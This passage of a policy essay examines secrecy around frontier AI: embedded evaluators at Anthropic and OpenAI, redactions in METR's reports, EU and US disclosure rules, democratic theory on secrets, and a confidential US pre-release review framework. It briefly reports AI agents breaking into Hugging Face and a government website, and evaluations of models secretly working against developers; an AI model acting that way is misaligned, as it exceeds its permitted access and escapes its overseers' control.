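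The public sentence was accurate if the central estimate was right, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. Trade secrecy can't easily explain the omission, because "roughly two" would reveal no more about Anthropic's methods than "not yet two" does. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

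In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of mid-July was low. Unlike Anthropic, METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public version of the report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

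On the same day, 5 November, METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

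Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both publications. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

This is much better than a silent redaction, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and so does one of its published results. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier figures, or its models may be less tuned to the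 tests than its rivals' are. Outside specialists might be able to settle such questions, but only if they can see the data.

### Have the companies kept their September promises?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for evaluators.

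Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

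A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what was removed.

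Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three access levels, and evaluators at the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level and is reviewing the part of the August report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said it might expand SecureBio's access and publication rights after that review. A trial period may be reasonable for a new evaluator, but until it ends, Anthropic has the editorial control that Amodei said evaluators should be free of.

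Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. Faculty and METR both depend on Anthropic for access, but Accenture could also lose sales.

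OpenAI took longer. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
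- Transluce is to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of how its models behave, according to its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is to analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The last of these may give outsiders the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January. But Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor if its main readers are the people whose work it examines.

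These assessors have less access than employees do. Apollo's researchers may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (a copy of an NPR report), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx also said that staff interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

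Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some terms that favour Apollo. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unflattering, and if it declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, which seems right. Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI has begun a useful but narrower programme.

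### What European law requires

Evaluators have only the access they can negotiate, whereas regulators can demand some information by law. The EU AI Act gives the strongest powers to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable models, such as assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand further information and, if that isn't enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the source code.

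The law lets regulators see nearly everything, but Article 78 requires them to keep most of it confidential. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Signatories send the AI Office a full Model Report by the time they put a model on the European market, and may redact only what national security law requires. The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality terms allow, so a restrictive contract with an evaluator can also keep information from the regulator.

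The code lets a company acting in good faith send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Customers may therefore have used the model for three weeks before the AI Office reads the complete case for its safety. The Act doesn't require the AI Office's approval for release, so its officials are mostly checking a decision the company has already made.

Signatories also have to involve outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail. Charnock and colleagues interpret it as requiring, at a minimum, access before release to versions of the model with few safeguards and to the reasoning records of those versions, though companies could reasonably dispute some of that interpretation.

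### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, including how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts a document must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

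California's officials don't automatically receive that text. Companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, by default every three months, and the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. State officials may therefore know something about a dangerous unreleased model that the public doesn't, but much less than the AI Office could find out.

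New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 allowed redactions on some wider grounds, such as employees' and customers' privacy, but let the attorney general see a nearly unredacted safety plan on request. The governor and legislature then agreed on amendments that largely follow California's text, including its grounds for redaction, but set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

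| | What the developer may withhold from the public | Deadline for reporting an incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other legal duties | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
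| New York | Largely the same as California | 72 hours |

Illinois's SB 315 also relies on auditors. An auditor can check that a company's published framework is complete by reading it, but needs internal records to find out whether the company followed it.

The deadlines in the table also cover less than they seem to. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. ITPro reports that after the Hugging Face breach, AI companies admitted to incidents that included the hacking of an Australian government website. California's rule might not apply if an agent enters a government website and reads people's records but injures nobody. The EU code gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches to the AI Office. Neither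 rule requires a developer to tell the foreign government whose website its agent entered, although that government most needs to know quickly, so that it can fix the vulnerability and find out whose data the agent saw.

Lawsuits may reveal more, because a court can force a company to produce documents that no disclosure law covers, though usually long after the decisions they concern. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

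### Trade secrets, security and privilege

Companies most often defend these limits by citing trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this argument most fully when METR published its November study. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

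McCandlish's argument is a good reason to withhold methods from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from METR, which had agreed to let Anthropic redact its reports. Anthropic did show METR a great deal. The argument also doesn't justify withholding conclusions. Anthropic let METR publish the finding that progress had roughly doubled, which is probably the part most likely to make rivals hurry. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it also had a commercial interest in how the findings looked. That doesn't make McCandlish's argument wrong, but it is a reason to let someone other than Anthropic judge each redaction.

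A related worry is that evaluators will carry secrets from one company to another. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. The ban would do little harm if there were plenty of qualified evaluators, but at present there are few. Having employees watch could do more harm, because an employee with doubts about a model is unlikely to voice them to an evaluator while a colleague is listening.

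Security is a stronger reason to withhold some kinds of information. An evaluator who knows exactly when a filter blocks a request also knows how to get past it, and white-box access might help someone steal the weights. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that companies can reduce the risk with secure rooms, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file. Evaluators can also work through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

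The earlier arithmetic suggests that a small team of evaluators adds little to the risk of a leak when many employees already know the secret. If 200 employees know it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, adding six evaluators with the same leak rate raises the chance of a leak from 86.6% to 87.4%. If only 20 employees know, the chance rises from 18% to 23%. Security is therefore a good reason to withhold the few secrets that hardly anyone inside the company knows, but not test results that hundreds of staff can read.

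Anthropic also keeps legally privileged information from METR. In American law, privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. A company that voluntarily shows such a communication to an outsider may lose the protection, and an opponent in court could then demand to see it. California's lawsuit gives OpenAI good reason to take that risk seriously.

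Legal privilege protects what a company tells its lawyers, but the underlying facts remain open to discovery. A lawyer's memo on whether an incident broke the law may be privileged, while the logs of what the model did generally are not. Evaluators rarely need the memo. But a company might have its lawyers run the whole investigation of an incident and then treat all the results as privileged, including the only clear account of what went wrong. To avoid this, engineers could first write a factual record that evaluators can read, and the lawyers could give their advice in a separate document.

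## What does secrecy cost in democratic legitimacy?

Outside evaluators and regulators can improve a company's decisions while keeping its secrets. But a release also affects people who will never read an evaluator's report. Keeping some things from them is compatible with democracy. Which secrets are acceptable and who may decide to keep them are harder questions, and political philosophers were working on them long before AI.

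### Kant's test and its limits

In an appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for any policy that affects other people's rights. A policy fails the test, and is unjust, if it could succeed only in secret because everyone would resist it once they knew the principle behind it. One of his examples is a large state that intends to absorb a small neighbour whose land lies in its way. If the large state announced this intention, other small states would unite against it.

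A policy that passes this test may still be unjust. Kant pointed out that a ruler with overwhelming power can safely announce an unjust plan, because nobody can stop him. Applying the test to every detail would also rule out too much. If the police announced where their unmarked cars were, they would catch few speeding drivers, but they can openly say that they use unmarked cars, and most drivers would accept that.

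Another weakness is that officials can apply the test in their heads. An official who is sure the public would approve of a secret policy may be wrong, and nobody outside the office can point out the mistake.

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, addressed this weakness in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Democracy requires publicity, he writes, but some policies that citizens want would fail if officials carried them out in the open. He argues that a secret can be legitimate if the decision to keep it was made openly, and he calls this "second-order publicity". Citizens don't know the secret, but they know roughly what officials are hiding and why, and they or their representatives can end the secrecy.

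The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, in *Legal Secrets* (1988), calls a secret "shallow" if people know someone is hiding something from them, and "deep" if they don't suspect it. Thompson's condition rules out deep secrets, because nobody can debate a secret they don't know exists.

### Experts behind closed doors

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, used the word "guardianship" for rule by an expert minority, which someone might defend on the grounds that ordinary people can't judge technical questions. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that Americans had in effect handed nuclear strategy over to guardians.

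Dahl rejected the comparison between guardianship and surgery, which defenders of guardianship make because nobody puts surgery to a vote. He replied that a patient can refuse a doctor's advice or find another doctor, whereas people under guardians have given up that final say. He also argued, at more length in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), that technical knowledge doesn't settle policy questions, because these also involve moral judgements and trade-offs. An engineer may be able to estimate how much a model would help criminals hack into hospitals, but that doesn't qualify her to decide how much of this risk patients should bear so that other people can have better software.

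Dahl's objection allows voters to delegate a decision about AI, as they delegate most things. But they need to know enough to tell whether the people they trusted are doing what they wanted, which doesn't require reading every test log.

In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), Simone Chambers weighed how secrecy affects discussion. Secrecy can make a discussion more thoughtful, because people in private can admit doubts, change their minds and consider unpopular options without looking weak. In front of an audience, they are tempted to flatter it or repeat simple slogans. But secrecy can also make the discussion less answerable to people outside it, because participants have to persuade only one another and may settle for reasons that suit only those present.

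Some evidence on how much publicity reduces candour comes from the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 its interest-rate committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found both better preparation and more conformity among newer members, and concluded that the improvement probably outweighed the harm. Live broadcasts might have had a larger effect than transcripts published five years later.

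A closed discussion can also have a public result. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret for nearly four months, and James Madison later said that a public debate would not have produced a constitution. When the meetings ended, the delegates published the text, and state conventions debated it before it took effect. People could therefore read the rules they would have to live under, even though they didn't know who had said what in the meetings.

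### The hydrogen bomb

President Truman's decision in January 1950 to pursue the hydrogen bomb is a good test of these ideas because it raised both technical and moral questions and was made almost entirely in secret.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In October, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, considered whether the United States should respond with a crash programme to build a far more powerful weapon. All eight members present advised against it. Six wrote that the weapon might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the country should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. Three of the five commissioners also opposed the programme.

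The scientists recommended declassifying enough for the government to state its policy publicly. They suggested that the statement could mention the bomb's main fuel without explaining how to set the bomb off. Truman didn't take this advice before deciding. He referred the question to three senior officials, met them on 31 January for about seven minutes, and announced that day that work on the bomb would continue. The scientists' report remained classified until the 1970s.

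The decision passes Kant's test, since it survived Truman's announcement, and polls from the time suggest that most Americans approved. It does less well by Thompson's standard. Congress had openly passed a law in 1946 that made the design of nuclear weapons secret, so hiding how the bomb would work had second-order publicity, but nobody had openly decided that citizens shouldn't hear about the choice until it had been made.

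Dahl's worry also fits, though in an unexpected way, since the experts urged restraint. Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, was one of the few elected politicians who knew the details, and he pressed Truman to go ahead. Telling more representatives might only have added to that pressure.

Partial publicity may have done harm too. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson let slip on television that scientists were working on a superbomb. According to the journal of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, Truman said at the January meeting that they could have re-examined the matter quietly if Johnson hadn't spoken, and that people were now so excited that he had no real alternative. The public had learned enough to be alarmed, but didn't know that the government's own scientists opposed the weapon or that two of them had proposed a pledge.

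An open debate would probably have ended in the same decision, given how frightened Americans were of the Soviet Union. But because of the secrecy, hardly anyone could argue for the pledge while it was still possible to try it.

### How the US review of AI models became confidential

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a US government review of advanced AI models before their release (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to devise a classified way of testing models' cyber capabilities, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers that would let the government have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other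 "trusted partners", whom officials would help to choose.

Press reports often describe this period as 30 days before public release. Under the order, the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The order also states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence.

According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, the White House wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and considered such oversight a threat to free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the criteria for choosing models were vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order didn't define a covered frontier model.

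A week after the order, the public lost its main official source on what the models could do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for the government and had published some of its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. CAISI was to keep testing models internally.

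The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This concern is a good reason to leave some findings out of a report, but a weak one for publishing no reports.

Some of the objections came from Trump's own party. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office (Budd, 2026). His office's press release four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the halt as part of a longer decline. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new head four days after he started, and in May the Commerce Department had taken down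 a web page about its testing agreements with three companies.

The reports were easy to stop because nothing guaranteed that they would continue. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency.

### A finished framework that only companies could read

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order had made the cyber tests secret but not the framework, and many people expected to read it. The official said that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

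The next day officials went through the framework with selected companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Three sources told Axios that the White House had no plans to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Other companies, researchers and allied governments had to guess what was in it.

This secrecy can put some companies at a commercial disadvantage. A company that knows the rules can plan a launch around them, while one that doesn't may find out late that its model falls under them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes the resulting unease among smaller developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Chambers would worry about just this kind of closed discussion, in which three large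 companies helped to shape rules that also affect their smaller rivals, and the rivals can't check whether the rules favour anyone.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four federal agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to request government records. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. On 1 September it sued for a quicker answer. Its *Complaint* (2026) describes how secrecy blocks each of the usual checks on government: Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, courts can't review a decision they can't identify, and a company that officials exclude can't find out why.

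The complaint also cites GOLD EAGLE as an example of what this means for Congress. The White House announced it in July as a clearinghouse through which companies and the government share information about software flaws. It seems to depend on a law that protects companies from lawsuits over the information they share. That protection was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Congress therefore had to consider renewing the protection even though the government hadn't said who was taking part in GOLD EAGLE or on what terms.

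More than two dozen organisations also sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to the free-market R Street Institute.

### What the government released and what it withheld

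The White House science office sent the first records, totaling 132 pages, in September. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out almost everything. He could learn little except that Kratsios and another technology official had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms that GOLD EAGLE offers AI companies, the documents that identify the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The government refused the whole request on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

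The refusal consisted of a letter and a Vaughn index, in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its legal reason. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises both documents.

| Records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Main grounds for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The framework itself | 7 | 31 July | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, privileged discussions |
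| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged discussions |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same law, confidential business information |
| Total: 30 records | 60 | | |

One page number appears under two entries, so adding up the page ranges gives 61 instead of 60. The 132 pages from September are a separate batch, which one office released with heavy redactions in response to the original request. The narrower request, sent to all four agencies, covered the 60 pages, and the agencies withheld every page in full. Adding the two figures would be misleading because some records could be in both batches.

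The framework is only seven pages long, so it is probably an outline of a procedure rather than a detailed testing manual. Officials were already clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the practice began before the rules were written down.

The government offered the draft order from May as its record of the legal authority for both programmes. The draft is nine days older than the order Trump signed. The index lists nothing for the terms of GOLD EAGLE.

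The government's grounds for withholding the framework seem inconsistent with what it said in August. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but the White House official had defended not publishing the framework by saying that even unclassified documents could stay private. Part of the text may be classified, officials may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

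The privilege the government claims protects advice and drafts so that officials can speak freely before they decide. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies can't use it to hide rules they have adopted, because that would amount to secret law. The government could answer that a voluntary framework isn't law, or that the privilege covering the president's own communications is broader. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

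The administration has been more open about a separate voluntary agreement, the AI accord that six companies signed in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House named the companies on 3 December and said they are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and each have a board committee review compliance by 31 January. So the administration can evidently publish the terms of a voluntary agreement with AI companies when it wants to.

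### Which of these secrets can be justified?

The government is withholding several kinds of information, and the reasons for secrecy are much better for some than for others, but people often argue about "the secret framework" as if it were one secret.

| Information | Reason for keeping it secret | Did the government openly decide to keep it secret? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content of the cyber tests | Strong: developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn from them | Yes, in the published order |
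| The score that makes a model "covered" | Fairly strong: a developer could keep a model just below it | Yes, in the published order |
| How the review works and how officials choose partners | Weak for most of it | No, an unnamed official confirmed it afterwards |
| Which developers and partners take part | Mixed: early users may become targets for spies, and the lists come from confidential customer data | No |
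| Results | Strong for working attacks, weak for overall conclusions | No, the press revealed that CAISI had stopped publishing |
| Legal basis | Very weak, since naming a law reveals nothing dangerous | No |

The tests themselves come close to meeting Thompson's condition. Anyone can read the order and see that the benchmarks are classified, and Congress could change that. The president made the decision without much of the public debate Thompson would want, but people can at least object to it.

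CAISI's reports are the worst case by this standard. They had stopped, and the public learned this only because someone told a newspaper, so the stoppage was briefly a deep secret. The framework was a shallow secret from the start, which is why anyone could sue over it or write letters about it.

Kant's test is harder to apply because it concerns the principle behind a policy, and outsiders don't know what principle officials use to pick trusted partners. Officials could admit to choosing the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people and few would object, but they could not admit to choosing companies that are friendly to the administration. Protect Democracy raises favouritism as a possibility without alleging a particular case. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration's past retaliation against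 AI companies is a reason not to assume its good faith. Secrecy also hurts honest officials, because they can't show that they chose fairly.

Dahl's objection applies most directly to the threshold, even though the case for hiding the number is fairly strong. The NSA's staff are well placed to judge whether a model can break into a power grid. But how much of that ability should trigger a delay depends partly on who should bear which risks, and citizens could debate that without knowing the exact score. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* similarly argues that the order leaves the most important judgements to an intelligence agency with a culture of secrecy, where outsiders will struggle to contest them.

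Keeping participation secret makes the lack of published results worse. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but the public learned very little about Astra from his comments.

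Suppose developers release 100 models, and the government reviews 50 of them and finds problems in 10. The developers of the 40 clean models announce their results, assuming their agreements allow it, and everyone else stays silent. If the public knew which 50 models the government had reviewed, it could work out that the 10 silent ones had problems. Without that list, it would see 60 silent models, only about 17% of which had problems in a review. Publishing just the names of the reviewed models would therefore reveal a lot about the results without revealing any of the tests.

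### The defence of secrecy

In August, a columnist for Semafor defended the secrecy of the government's review. He conceded that secret tests for new medicines or cars would be alarming, but thought people were wrong to suspect the government of "hiding the ball", because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe, just as nobody knew how to certify aircraft in the 1920s. In his view, the real purpose of the review is to give the government a head start in cyber defence and attack, which it would want to keep private anyway.

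The second half of this argument is stronger. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs water systems, the government needs time to fix them before anyone else learns about them. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reports that the White House has likewise argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret. Confidentiality may also make a voluntary scheme work better, because a developer will show officials more if it trusts them to keep its secrets.

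Protect Democracy says in its complaint that it doesn't want the classified tests or thresholds, only the framework's text, the terms and names of those who take part, and the criteria for access. Those documents would show that a certain company had to wait 30 days, but not how to attack a water system. The names of the trusted partners are an exception. The government could deal with that by publishing the criteria and the number of partners in each industry without the names.

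The argument about immature methods mostly counts against secrecy, because new and unreliable methods most need outside critics, as Kantrowitz argued about secret research in general. Protect Democracy gives a current example. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it took about six weeks for OpenAI and outside investigators to publish detailed accounts that other developers could learn from. But nobody outside the review can tell whether the government tests for that kind of behaviour.

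The one good reply to this is that if the government's tests are poor, publishing them would show hostile states which dangers it can't detect. That might justify hiding the gaps in the tests, but not the seven pages on procedure. And if the framework contains as little as the columnist supposes, publishing it would do the government almost no harm.

Others would say the public has a weaker claim to see the rules of a voluntary scheme. That depends on how free companies are to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Companies that remember how Anthropic lost its market overnight in June may well agree. If companies don't feel able to refuse, officials are in practice deciding what the public may use and when, so the public has as much interest in seeing the rules as it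 would if they were law.

The rules were still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that no outsider knew which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute also tests models before release and may depend on American companies for access.

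### Models that the public never sees

All this concerns models that a developer means to release. The public may know even less about a model that stays inside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that when a company withholds a model, people outside also lose the chance to learn what exists.

Releasing a model informs people in a way that reports can't easily replace. Few voters or legislators will read a long account of a model's test scores, but many will try the model, and journalists and researchers will find things the company missed or didn't mention. Public debate about AI therefore tends to focus on the models people can use, and if the best models stay inside the companies, the debate falls behind without anyone noticing.

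How far public knowledge falls behind depends on the speed of progress and how long companies hold their models back. If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every six months, a three-month delay means the best internal model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the best public one can. With a one-year delay, the tasks are four times as long. People would then be voting, choosing careers and writing laws based on systems that were badly out of date.

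The government's review could widen this gap. Officials may get a model first, then trusted partners, and then everyone else. A month or two of unequal access is acceptable if it gives time to repair water systems. It would be more worrying if companies never released the model beyond the trusted partners, because a permanent group of insiders would then know what AI can do while other people, including their competitors and most legislators, did not. Kokotajlo expressed a similar fear about companies that train their most powerful systems in secret.

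At their meeting on 3 December, officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be correct, but people who can neither use the systems involved nor read the evidence have to take it on trust, even though cryptography protects nearly everyone's bank account and messages.

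A company should not release a dangerous model just to educate the public. If a model could help a moderately skilled group shut down hospitals, the harm from letting everyone try it would far outweigh the benefit of informing them. But a company can withhold a model and still tell people what it can do, how it behaved in tests and what the company now uses it for. Rivals would learn something from that too, as they would from a release. A company that refuses to release or describe a model should have a separate reason for each decision, because the danger of letting people use the model is usually not a reason to hide that it exists.

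## Which arrangements inform decision-makers without informing everyone?

A company can tell its board about an attack while keeping the attack code from the public. But whoever holds the information often has an interest in who hears it, so the company needs rules about who reads what, and when. Six arrangements could supply those rules, and most already exist, though often outside AI.

### Judging the risk before opening the commercial case

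In a two-stage procedure, a risk panel compares the evidence with thresholds that the company wrote down before testing began. No one opens the commercial case until the panel has signed its finding. This applies the idea behind sequential unmasking to release decisions. It keeps the launch date and the revenue forecast from influencing the finding, while executives still see everything before they decide.

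The closest evidence comes from government purchasing. Some governments make bidders submit their price in a separate envelope, which officials open only after scoring each bid's quality. In *Cognitive Biases in Government Procurement* (2014), Omer Dekel and Amos Schurr reported experiments in which evaluators who knew the prices gave the cheapest bidder better marks for quality. A low price is hardly evidence of high quality, so the separate envelope removes a bias without withholding information the evaluators need to score quality.

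Some scientific journals do something similar by accepting a study based on its plan, before anyone has results. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that 44% of such studies in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. Researchers may use this process mainly for their riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

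The procedure doesn't protect the thresholds from commercial influence, because the people who write them know that the company hopes to sell the model. Fixed thresholds can also miss a danger that nobody foresaw, so the panel needs permission to report dangers that no threshold covers. The company also has to define which information counts as "commercial". OpenAI lists market analyses among the sources for its risk assessments in its governance framework. The panel should read such analyses if they study how widely people already use comparable models, but not if they are sales projections.

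### Reports in tiers

A company can write one full report and give each audience a version with some passages removed. A note at each gap states how much is missing and why. This keeps dangerous details secret while letting readers ask about what was removed. A Vaughn index similarly lists what has been withheld from government records and why.

The notes can reveal too much. An attacker who reads "Two pages on unpatched flaws in a popular browser" learns where to look, so the notes have to use fairly broad categories.

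Replacing a sentence is a bigger problem than cutting it, because a replacement leaves no gap to mark. Anthropic did this with its estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. A tiered system therefore needs a rule that shorter versions may delete words but not replace them, unless the company labels the replacement.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people judge better when they can see where the gaps are. The best support for tiers is that METR, which had both versions of Anthropic's report, could tell the public that one of them understated the acceleration.

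### A reviewer who sees everything and publishes a conclusion

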